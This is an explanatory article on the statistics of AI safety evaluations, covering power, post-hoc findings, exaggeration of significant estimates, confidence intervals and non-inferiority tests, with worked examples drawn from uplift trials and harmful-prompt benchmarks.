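# Interpreting underpowered safety evaluations and post-hoc findings of significant harm

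## What an underpowered evaluation and a post-hoc finding are

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests whether the system could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests, often before a release, and developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Many of the tests are small. A trial may have a few dozen people in each group, and a test set may contain a few hundred harmful prompts.

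Small tests leave readers with two kinds of result that are hard to interpret. In an underpowered evaluation with a null result, researchers report no significant harm, but they tested so few people or prompts that they would probably have missed a serious one. In a post-hoc finding, researchers report a significant harm that they noticed in the data but had not planned to test for. A single study can contain both a null result and post-hoc analyses that suggest an effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Active Site laboratory trial, found no significant difference on the main outcome, but models fitted post hoc pointed to some help from AI.

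### The statistical terms, in one small trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system helps beginners complete a laboratory task with potential for misuse. They randomly assign 40 people to two groups, called the AI arm and the internet-only arm. Both arms can use the internet, but only the AI arm can use the system. In the AI arm, 8 of 20 people (40%) complete the task, compared with 4 of 20 (20%) in the internet-only arm.

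The null hypothesis is the claim that AI access makes no difference. Even if it is true, the random division will often leave more of the capable people in one arm. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways 12 successes could fall across two arms of 20, gives a p-value of 0.15 here. This means that chance alone would put 8 or more of the 12 successes in the AI arm about 15 times in 100. The p-value is not the probability that AI makes no difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of how people read statistics, lists that confusion among the common errors and found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced training.

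Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level, a threshold they choose beforehand, usually 0.05. A result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below the threshold, so one with a p-value of 0.15 is not. With four successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed ten to reach significance.

The figure of 0.15 comes from a one-sided test, which here counts only results where the AI arm does better. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the opposite direction and gives 0.30.

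A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true effect, built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Newcombe's method, which is common for small samples, gives an interval from about −8 to +44 percentage points for the observed difference of 20 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. In a single planned test, the probability of a false positive is at most the significance level. A false negative is a non-significant result where an effect does exist. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If AI access raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 people in each arm would have a power of only about 29%, so roughly seven in ten such trials would end in a report of no significant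 harm. The same trial would have a power of about 91% if AI access raised the success rate from 20% to 70%.

An evaluation is underpowered in relation to a particular effect. The relevant one is the smallest effect of concern, meaning the smallest harm that would change a decision, and decision-makers need to set it before they read the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for clarity about what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show, especially when limited resources have kept the sample small.

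The usual threshold of 0.05 is a convention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. In the 40-person trial, that threshold would cut the power to detect a doubling from 29% to about 7%. Under the guidelines, researchers are expected to compensate with larger samples. If the sample cannot grow, a stricter threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed harms, which may be a bad tradeoff when the harm is grave.

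"Significant" describes how badly chance alone accounts for the data, which depends as much on the size of the sample as on the size of the effect. It does not mean "large", and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* also lists that belief among the common errors. With 20,000 people in each arm, a rise from 20% to 21% would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.007, while a doubling in the 40-person trial gives 0.15. Some evaluators set a separate condition for size. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied help with planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. They counted a difference as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring range.

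### Planned and post-hoc analyses

The primary endpoint is the one outcome that researchers name in advance as a study's main test. Secondary endpoints are other outcomes they name in advance, such as partial completion or the time taken. Researchers can prove what they planned by pre-registering the study, which means depositing a dated protocol and analysis plan in a public registry before they collect data. In a confirmatory test, researchers fix the hypothesis, outcome and analysis before anyone sees the data. A post-hoc analysis is one that researchers choose after seeing the data.

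In the example with 40 people, the primary endpoint, task completion, showed no significant difference. Suppose someone then looks only at the participants who had never taken a laboratory course, and finds that 6 of 9 succeeded in the AI arm against 1 of 10 in the internet-only arm (one-sided p = 0.017). Among the other participants, the AI arm did slightly worse, with 2 of 11 succeeding against 3 of 10.

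The p-value of 0.017 would be valid if the researchers had named that subgroup in advance as their only test. They did not, and the calculation ignores the other subgroups they would have reported if the gap had appeared there instead. The p-value therefore understates how easily chance could produce such a gap, by an amount that depends on how many other places they looked or would have looked.

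The finding may still be true, since complete beginners may well be the people whom AI helps most. Unplanned findings of harm are also normal, because nobody can list every danger beforehand. The 2022 CONSORT Harms checklist, a reporting standard for clinical trials, has a separate item for reporting whether and how researchers identified harms they had not specified in advance. Planning is often loose even for expected outcomes. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy*, a review that applied the checklist to eight trials, judged that only three had adequately defined their planned outcomes.

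### Three kinds of evaluation and what each one counts

Every calculation above depends on the number of independent observations, and what counts as one observation differs between evaluations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated assessments, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), and human uplift trials as the main ways to evaluate misuse. For statistical purposes, it helps to separate uplift trials, benchmarks of harmful prompts, and repeated runs of an AI agent.

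**Uplift trials.** Uplift is how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI system than with other resources alone. Each participant counts as one observation, or each team if people work in teams. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, which covered both harmless and dangerous tasks. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Measuring the same person more than once does not enlarge the sample. In the Amazon study, experts rated each participant's plan four to six times, and Gupta and colleagues averaged the ratings so that each plan had one score. A large total can also mislead if it is divided among many groups. The Amazon study had 527 usable participants, but it split them across four domains with three groups in each, and no group had more than 49 people.

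**Benchmarks of harmful prompts.** Researchers give a model a fixed list of prompts and score each reply as harmful or not. Each prompt counts as one observation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of how easily prompts and replies can be confused in the count. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a reply from its Claude 2 model that was worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The report supports a rate per prompt of 4 in 328, but not a rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, because it omits how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Similar prompts also tend to succeed or fail together. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, 500 prompts written in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information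 as 263 independent prompts.

**Repeated runs of an agent.** An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. Researchers put it in a simulated situation, run it many times and count the runs in which it does something harmful. Each run from a fresh start counts as one observation, however many actions the agent takes. Kaur applies the same rule to human red-teamers, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has carried out one trial. Two hundred runs of one scenario give a precise rate for that scenario but little information about others, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs for a claim about the agent's conduct in general.

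### Why the samples stay small

Human trials are slow and expensive. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. He thinks skilled staff limit such trials more than money does, since most of the cost is fixed and adding another model to an existing trial is cheap.

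Suitable participants are scarce. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 participants. They excluded anyone with too much training in the relevant science, and for three of the four domains they also required at least one college-level course in it. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and actual attackers, the people of most interest, are not available at all. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed use students or professionals instead.

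Many evaluations also carry an information hazard, meaning that their tasks or results could help an attacker. Keeping them secret limits what researchers can learn from one another. Three of the 16 studies in the interviews were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons, and outsiders cannot pool the results of small studies without access to them.

Release schedules add time pressure. According to METR's author, deployment is usually planned for days or a few weeks after a model's training ends, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. A team that wants to repeat a trial on a newer model has to recruit new people.

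Prompts and agent runs cost far less than human participants, but evaluations that use them can still be underpowered when the harm is rare. Suppose that one model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect the difference with 80% power. The eight public test suites in that paper have between 250 and 2,100 items, which gives them 15% to 59% power. These figures illustrate the size of the shortfall but do not rank the suites, because the 1% rate is assumed and two of the suites do not measure harmful replies. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, 520 prompts would produce half a harmful reply on average.

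Some researchers doubt that power is the right guide for hands-on laboratory studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats such studies as descriptive, and suggests at least 100 people with AI access as a reasonable start for detecting a success that happens about 1% of the time. But 37% of studies with a group of 100 would still show no successes, so skipping the power calculation does not remove the risk of missing a real effect.

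### Which direction counts as harm

A harm finding is a result that points to more danger. In an uplift trial, this means that the AI arm does better, whereas in a drug trial, patients doing better on the drug is good news. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI access.

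In a test of a safeguard, by contrast, researchers compare a model with and without some protection, such as a filter or extra training, and harm means that the protected version does worse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a defence against harmful requests spread over a conversation. Its main measure is the share of dialogues that stay safe, with roughly 500 to 1,400 dialogues in each test suite. A harm finding would be a lower share with the defence than without it. The evaluation also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. These refusals inconvenience users but do not indicate more danger.

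Direction matters most with one-sided tests. Suppose researchers expect a safeguard to reduce harm, but an agent acts harmfully in 4 of 20 runs without it and 11 of 20 with it. The planned one-sided test for a benefit gives a p-value of 0.996, which a hurried reader might record as "no significant benefit". A one-sided test for harm on the same data gives 0.024. But researchers who switch the test's direction after seeing the data have two chances of a false positive, each up to 5%, so the true risk can approach 10%. A two-sided test planned from the start would have given 0.048 and kept the risk within 5%.

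## Calculate what the evaluation could detect and how far it would exaggerate

Readers can calculate what an evaluation could detect before they look at its result, using the sample size, the significance level, the success rate without AI and the smallest effect of concern. For example, suppose a trial has 50 people in the AI arm and 50 in the internet-only arm, which is close to the median size of the trials that Paskov and colleagues surveyed. Without AI, 10% of people complete the task. The smallest effect of concern is a rise to 20%, and the researchers plan a one-sided test at the 5% level. The trial has a power of about 40%, so it would miss a rise to 20% about 60% of the time.

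### Power and sample size for two success rates

The base rate, p₀, is the success rate without AI, which is 0.10 here. The smallest effect of concern, d, is also 0.10, so the success rate with AI is p₁ = 0.20. Each arm has n = 50 people.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the result varies by chance. For a continuous outcome, this requires a separate guess at how much the outcome varies between people. In a blood-pressure example, *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) uses a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg from past experiments to plan a trial that could detect a fall of 15 mm Hg. Success rates need no separate guess, because a group with success rate p has variance p(1 − p).

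The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. If AI makes no difference, both arms share one success rate, which the test takes to be the average of the two, p̄ = 0.15. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then

SE₀ = √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) = √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85/50) = 0.0714

If AI really does raise the rate from 10% to 20%, the standard error is slightly different:

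SE₁ = √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/n) = √((0.09 + 0.16)/50) = 0.0707

A one-sided 5% test requires an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors, which is 1.645 × 0.0714 = 0.117, or about 12 percentage points. Observed differences scatter around the true value of 10 points, so more than half of all such trials fall short of 12. The exact share that gets there is the power:

power = Φ((d − 1.645 × SE₀)/SE₁) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.40

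Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Researchers who are planning a trial turn the formula round and solve for n. The usual target is 80% power, which brings in a second constant, 0.842:

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]²/d² ≈ 156.6

The trial would need 157 people per arm, or 314 in all, which is more than three times as many as it has.

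Both results rest on the normal approximation, which treats the difference between two counts as if it followed a bell curve. Adding up the exact probabilities of every pair of success counts that reaches significance gives a power of 39.8%, so the approximation is good. Fisher's exact test, which the 40-person example used, is stricter. It has a power of about 31% in this design and needs about 177 people per arm to reach 80%. If AI makes no difference and 10% of people succeed in both arms, Fisher's test gives a false positive in about 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.2% for the test behind the formulas above. A report that states its power should therefore also name the test.

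The other inputs matter more. A two-sided 5% test would cut the power from 40% to 29% and raise the required sample to 199 people per arm. A one-sided test at 0.005, the stricter threshold from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, would cut the power to 12% and require 297 per arm. Effect size matters most because the sample-size formula divides by its square. If a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15% were enough to change a decision, the trial would have 19% power to detect it and would need 540 people per arm. With 50 per arm, the trial reaches 80% power only if AI raises the success rate from 10% to about 30%.

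### A wrong guess at the base rate

There may be no earlier study of the same task with similar people, so researchers often have to guess the base rate. A small pilot helps little, because one success among ten people is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

How much a wrong guess about the base rate matters depends on whether the researchers defined the effect of concern as an absolute rise, such as 10 percentage points, or a relative one, such as a doubling. These two definitions are equivalent only when the base rate is 10%.

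| True base rate | Power to detect a 10-point rise (50 per arm) | People per arm for 80% | Power to detect a doubling (50 per arm) | People per arm for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 111 | 24% | 343 |
| 10% | 40% | 157 | 40% | 157 |
| 20% | 31% | 231 | 71% | 64 |
| 30% | 27% | 281 | 92% | 33 |

At higher base rates, a 10-point rise is harder to detect because success rates vary more from sample to sample as they approach 50%, but a doubling is easier because it is a larger increase in percentage points. The figures for the 5% base rate are more approximate than the others, since an arm of 50 would have only two or three successes.

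Suppose the researchers recruit 157 people per arm, but 20% of the internet-only arm succeeds instead of the expected 10%. Their power to detect a 10-point rise is then 66%, not 80%. If only 5% of that arm succeeds and they were looking for a doubling, their power is 51%. Once the internet-only arm has finished, a reader can check whether the planned power was realistic by putting that arm's success rate into the formula and keeping d at the value the researchers fixed in advance.

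For safety, it matters whether the detectable effect is defined as a ratio or as an absolute difference. A doubling from 5% to 10% means five more capable people in every hundred, while a doubling from 30% to 60% means thirty more. If a report claims "80% power to detect a doubling", readers can't tell how large a harm the evaluation could detect unless the report also states the base rate.

### How far a significant estimate overshoots

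A significant result from a trial with low power can also mislead. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed that researchers calculate two further properties of a design, before and after collecting data. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The sign error rate, or Type S error, is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction.

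The worked design makes it easy to see where the exaggeration comes from. Suppose AI really does raise success from 10% to 20%, and the trial measures this perfectly, with 5 successes in the internet-only arm and 10 in the AI arm. The one-sided p-value is 0.08, so the researchers report no significant harm. A difference becomes significant only above about 12 points, although this threshold shifts a little with the observed rates. The trials that report harm are therefore mostly those in which chance has pushed the difference above its true value. Their average is the mean of a bell curve with everything below the threshold cut off:

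average significant estimate = d + SE₁ × φ(c)/power, where c = (0.117 − d)/SE₁ = 0.25

φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. The calculation gives 0.10 + 0.0707 × 0.387/0.402 = 0.168, or about 17 points when the truth is 10. The exaggeration ratio is 1.7. Listing all the pairs of counts gives the same average, and Fisher's test raises it to 18 points. With 157 people per arm, the average significant estimate would be 11.4 points.

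The ratio depends heavily on the true effect, which nobody knows. The results below are for a one-sided test with a base rate of 10% and 50 people per arm.

| True difference | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9% | 13 points | 6.6 |
| 5 points | 19% | 14.5 points | 2.9 |
| 10 points | 40% | 17 points | 1.7 |
| 20 points | 81% | 23 points | 1.1 |

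As the true difference rises from 2 to 10 points, the average significant estimate rises only from 13 to 17, so a significant difference of 15 points in this trial barely helps a reader tell a trivial effect from a serious one.

Gelman and Carlin say exaggeration starts to become a problem at a power of about 50%. At 80% power, a two-sided test has an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) gives a ratio of 1.58 for a two-sided test with 40% power and 48 people per group. The one-sided test in the worked design has a higher ratio at the same power because it can reach 40% with a smaller true effect, so the same overshoot is a larger fraction of that effect.

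Replications suggest that published effects do shrink like this. Altoè and colleagues cite a project that repeated many psychology experiments, usually with more power, and found an average standardised effect of 0.20, where the original studies had reported 0.40. Another project, which repeated social science experiments, also found about half the original effect on average. Altoè and colleagues attribute only part of this shrinkage to low power. Researchers who choose among analyses, and journals that prefer significant results, would also produce some of it.

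### Which true effect to assume

The calculation needs an assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin say should come from outside the data, such as from a review of earlier research, and should preferably be a range of values. They describe using the trial's own estimate as a vicious circle, because a significant estimate from a small study has to be large, and a large estimate makes the study look adequately powered. For example, if the trial finds a significant difference of 17 points and the analyst treats this as the true effect, the trial appears to have had 71% power and an exaggeration ratio of 1.2.

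One of their examples concerns a survey of 2,972 people. Among parents in the most attractive category, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% among other parents, and the p-value was 0.015. Gelman and Carlin calculated a standard error of 3.3 points from the 8-point difference and the p-value. They then consulted the literature on sex ratios at birth, which shows that most influences move the ratio by less than 2 points and extreme deprivation by up to 3. A significant estimate from this survey would be, on average, about eight times too large if the true difference were as large as 1 point, and about 25 times too large if it were 0.3 points.

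They also advise against using the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because it may be far larger than anything plausible. Estimating how inflated a reported harm is does require effects that are plausible in light of other evidence. But judging whether an evaluation could have caught a dangerous effect still requires the smallest effect of concern, even if such an effect is unlikely, because missing it would have serious consequences.

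Plausible effect sizes are harder to find for AI than for sex ratios. Trials of earlier models on similar tasks are a starting point, but a newer model may be more capable, so its true effect may lie outside the range of past results. Past estimates may also be exaggerated in the same way if researchers mainly published the significant ones. When plausible values are this uncertain, Gelman and Carlin recommend considering a broad range of scenarios. In the worked trial, for example, a significant estimate of 17 points is close to what one would expect if the true effect were 10 points, and it would also be unsurprising if the true effect were 5.

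### Significant results in the wrong direction

If the true effect is very small compared with the standard error, a significant result can have the wrong sign almost as easily as the right one. In the survey of parents, a true difference of 0.3 points would give a significant result the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Another study discussed in the same paper reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points at the upper end of what was plausible, since voters' preferences barely moved during the campaign. On that assumption, the study had 6% power, its significant estimates would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

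Sign errors become common only when power is below about 10%. In the worked design with a two-sided test, about 1 in 800 significant results would have the wrong sign if the true rise were 10 points, compared with 18% if it were 2 points and 32% if it were 1 point.

In a one-sided test for harm, the only possible sign error is a false alarm, in which the trial finds significant uplift even though AI access made people worse at the task, perhaps because they followed wrong advice. If AI access lowered the success rate from 10% to 8%, about 2% of trials would find significant uplift. For evaluations of the usual size, exaggeration is a much bigger concern than sign error, unless the true effect is close to zero.

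### Objections to the exaggeration ratio

Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he recommends the tools to others but would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise data by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman later described the calculations as having "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results. Lakens found this surprising because the 2014 paper had recommended them much more forcefully.

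Altoè has also become more cautious. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), which he co-wrote, argues that the two measures don't help to design a study properly or to interpret its results. It still supports using them in teaching and in the discussion sections of studies that did not follow good practice. Instead of the exaggeration ratio, it favors the critical effect size (the smallest observed difference that would reach significance) or an estimate corrected for selection. To address sign errors, it recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero.

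The critical effect size is useful to readers of a safety evaluation because they can calculate it without guessing the true effect. In the worked trial it is about 12 points, so any smaller estimate of harm would not have been reported as significant. The exaggeration ratio adds how much significant estimates would overstate the true effect on average, under a stated assumption about its size.

Testing against a minimum effect is more demanding than testing against zero. To show that AI adds more than 10 points, the observed difference in the worked trial would have to exceed roughly 22 points. If the true effect were exactly 10, only about 5% of trials would exceed that threshold. This test suits a researcher who wants to establish that a harm is large, but it is a poor way to screen for harms with a small sample.

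### Does success despite low power imply a large effect?

A significant effect in a small study need not be large. Gelman and Carlin call it a common misconception that the effect must be large because such a weak test detected it. Altoè and colleagues discuss this misconception under the name "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger", and use a study with 40% power as their example.

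The argument is partly right, because large effects produce significant results more often. If a reader thought beforehand that true differences of 5, 10 and 20 points were equally likely, learning only that the worked trial was significant should shift those probabilities to about 13%, 29% and 58%, in proportion to the trial's power against each difference. But the reader normally also sees the estimate, and many significant estimates are barely above the threshold. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, about 86% of trials would show a difference larger than 12 points, so an observed difference of 12 points is evidence against an effect that large.

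The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Tour I Power* (2018) that a result that only just reaches significance is poor evidence for any effect the test had a high probability of detecting, because such an effect would probably have produced a larger difference. She credits the statistician Stephen Senn, who criticized the view that a significant result in a drug trial shows that the drug has the clinically relevant effect the trial was planned to detect. Senn called this view a "surprisingly widespread piece of nonsense".

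Mayo also defends a claim that sounds like the misconception. She writes that if a test had low power against some effect, a just-significant result is good evidence that the true effect is larger. The worked trial has only 9% power against a 2-point effect, so on her account a significant result is fairly good evidence that the true difference exceeds 2 points. Gelman and Carlin would warn that a true effect of 2 points appears as 13 points when it reaches significance.

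The two positions are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the result reached the reader. Mayo assumes that the test has passed an audit for selection, so the reader would have seen the result whatever it was. Gelman and Carlin describe the results that remain after a filter removes the non-significant ones. The filter's effect is easy to calculate for a one-sided 95% lower bound, which should fall below the true effect in 95% of trials. If the true difference is 10 points, the bound is too high in 5% of all trials. Those trials are all significant, and 40% of all trials are significant, so the bound is too high in about 12% of significant trials. If the true difference is 5 points, the bound is too high in about 27% of significant trials.

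If researchers planned a trial and would have published its results whether or not they were significant, a significant result supports Mayo's reading that some effect probably exists and its size is uncertain. If readers heard of the trial only because its result was significant, they should expect the effect to be smaller than the estimate. Low power does not make the effect larger in either case.

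### The share of significant findings that are true

Low power also lowers the chance that a significant finding is real. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, set out the calculation. It needs the power, the significance level α, and the odds R, before the study, that a tested hypothesis is true:

share of significant findings that are true = (power × R)/(power × R + α)

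Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible harms, 100 of them real, with trials like the one in the worked example. With 40% power, the trials detect 40 of the 100 real harms. They also give false positives for 5% of the other 900, which is 45. Of the 85 significant findings, 40 are true, or 47%. With 80% power, the trials detect 80 real harms and still give 45 false positives, so 64% of the significant findings are true.

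*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) puts the same calculation in a simpler form. A significant result from an unbiased study multiplies the odds that a harm is real by power/α, so power affects those odds only in relation to the false-positive rate. In the example trial, this factor is 0.40/0.05 = 8, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 8 to 9. At the stricter significance level of 0.005, power drops to 12%, but the factor rises to almost 24 and the share of significant findings that are true rises to 72%. However, the trials then miss 88 of the 100 real harms.

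The starting odds usually affect how likely a significant finding is to be true more than the power does. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, 89% of significant findings are true at 40% power and 94% at 80% power. If one in a hundred is true, the figures are 7% and 14%. Starting odds near one to one may well be reasonable for a planned main test of whether a capable model helps novices. For a single subgroup picked from many, one in ten or less is a better guess.

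Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the proportion of results that should not have counted as findings but do because researchers chose their outcomes or analyses flexibly. If this happens to 10% of the results that would otherwise have been non-significant, the 1,000 trials yield 46 true findings and about 130 false ones. The share of true findings drops from 47% to 26%, a larger loss than the gain from doubling the power.

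Goodman and Greenland (2007) questioned the model behind these figures in a response that reused Ioannidis's title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but found his proof somewhat circular and argued that his model severely reduces the weight of evidence any study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance level, and that many published p-values do lie between 0.01 and 0.05.

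In the worked trial, the factor of 8 is an average over all significant results, strong and weak. It gives a 47% probability that the harm is real. A result at exactly p = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a 10-point effect against no effect by slightly less than 4, which gives a probability of about 30%. A result at p = 0.001 multiplies them by about 29, which gives 76%. Readers who have the exact p-value should therefore not apply the 47% to every significant finding.

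Another difficulty is that the model divides hypotheses into true and false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines what happens when effects vary continuously, which matters for uplift trials because AI access probably has some effect on almost any task. Suppose the 900 "false" hypotheses involve true effects of 2 points, not zero. About 83 of them would then reach significance, alongside the 40 with effects of 10 points. Only a third of the significant findings would involve a true effect as large as the smallest one of concern, even though none would strictly be a false positive. It is more useful to ask how many significant findings reflect an effect large enough to matter, which depends on how common small effects are.

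Figures for a whole research field cannot replace a calculation for the evaluation at hand. An influential study had put the median power in neuroscience at 21%. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the 730 studies it covered and found that they fell into several distinct groups and that power varied widely between subfields. Power was extremely low among studies from meta-analyses that had found no effect, which is unsurprising because there may have been nothing to detect. They concluded that one summary number could not describe such a mixture. The same caution applies to AI evaluations, whose sample sizes differ by a factor of hundreds.

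### Power computed from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power of their test by assuming that the observed effect is the true one. Some statistical software prints this "observed power" automatically. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and showed that observed power gives no information beyond the p-value.

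Suppose that 9 of 50 people succeed in the AI arm and 6 of 50 in the internet-only arm. The difference is 6 percentage points, or 0.84 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is 0.20. Observed power is the probability that a normal variable centred on 0.84 exceeds the significance threshold of 1.645, which is 21%. Observed power and the p-value are both calculated from the 0.84 alone, so every one-sided normal test with a p-value of 0.20 has an observed power of 21%, whatever its sample size or subject. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%. Non-significant results always give less, so an analyst using this test can never truthfully report high observed power for a non-significant result.

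Using observed power to compare two trials leads to a paradox. Suppose a second trial of the same size ends with 10 successes against 5, which gives a p-value of 0.08 and an observed power of 40%. The second trial is stronger evidence that AI helps, because it has the larger difference and the smaller p-value. But someone who trusts observed power would conclude that it supports "no effect" more strongly, since it had more power and its result still wasn't significant.

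Power calculated for an effect size chosen independently of the trial's results does not have this defect. The worked trial had about 40% power to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, whatever difference it went on to observe. If AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would still have ended without a significant result about 60% of the time. Knowing this after the trial stops a reader from treating the null result as reassurance. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) makes the related point that objections to observed power do not apply to every power analysis done after data collection.

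But Hoenig and Heisey object to this kind of calculation too when researchers use it to show that an effect is absent. In their example, the estimated effect is 2 with a standard error of about 1.03, which just misses significance in a two-sided 5% test. The test had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, so a researcher relying on power would consider 4 unlikely. Yet the 95% confidence interval, −0.01 to 4.01, includes 4. Hoenig and Heisey conclude that researchers should use the interval to decide which effects the data rule out.

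The example is less damaging than it looks because 4 lies at the edge of the interval. A one-sided test of the claim that the effect is at least 4 gives a p-value of 0.026. This is almost exactly one minus the power because the result only just missed significance. If the estimate had been zero, the evidence against 4 would have been far stronger, but the power would still have been 97%. Using power alone means treating every non-significant result as if it had landed at the threshold. Mayo accepts the inference from high power to a small effect for this reason, but considers the fixed cut-off too coarse because it ignores where the result fell.

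That coarse answer is often enough for a quick reading. In the worked trial, a non-significant result is moderate evidence against a rise from 10% to 30%, because a rise that large would have reached significance about 81% of the time. It is only weak evidence against a rise to 20%.

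## Put an interval on the result and see what a null result rules out

Suppose the worked trial, with 50 people in each arm, ends with 6 successes in the AI arm and 5 in the internet-only arm. The difference is 2 percentage points and far from significant, so a summary might say "no significant uplift". A confidence interval shows how little this excludes. With observed success rates of 12% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is

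SE = √(0.12 × 0.88/50 + 0.10 × 0.90/50) = 0.0626

The approximate 95% interval is therefore 2 ± 1.96 × 6.26 points, or −10 to +14. Newcombe's method gives −11 to +15. The smallest effect of concern, a rise of 10 points, lies inside both intervals, so AI access may have doubled the success rate. It may also have made no difference or made people worse at the task. But the trial is evidence against a rise of 20 points, which lies outside both intervals.

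Larger trials with the same success rates would support different conclusions.

| People per arm | Successes (AI, internet-only) | 95% interval, in points | Significant harm? | Rules out a 10-point rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6, 5 | −10 to +14 | No | No |
| 200 | 24, 20 | −4 to +8 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 240, 200 | +0.1 to +3.9 | Yes | Yes |

Only the largest trial found a significant harm, but it also gives the strongest evidence against a 10-point rise. A summary would report both smaller trials as "no significant uplift", although only one of them rules out a harm large enough to matter.

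Medical statisticians have made the same complaint about drug trials for decades. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) classifies non-significant trials by comparing the interval with the smallest difference that would matter to patients. A trial is inconclusive if the interval includes a difference of that size, "negative" if the interval excludes a worthwhile benefit but leaves harm possible, and "neutral" if the interval excludes both. Many published reports ignore these distinctions, and a 2019 count that Tanboga cites found that more than half of the trials with non-significant results claimed "no difference" or "no benefit" in their abstracts. In an uplift trial, the upper end of the interval matters most.

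### Tests that require evidence of safety

An ordinary test starts from the null hypothesis of no harm, which a small trial rarely has enough data to reject. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the harm is at least as large as a stated margin, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject that. The name comes from drug trials meant to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one. In a safety evaluation, the natural margin is the smallest effect of concern.

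A trial passes the test if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval lies below the margin. For the trial with 6 successes against 5, the upper end is 2 + 1.645 × 6.26 = 12.3 points, so the trial fails a 10-point margin (p = 0.10). With 200 people per arm and the same success rates, the upper end would be about 7 points and the trial would pass.

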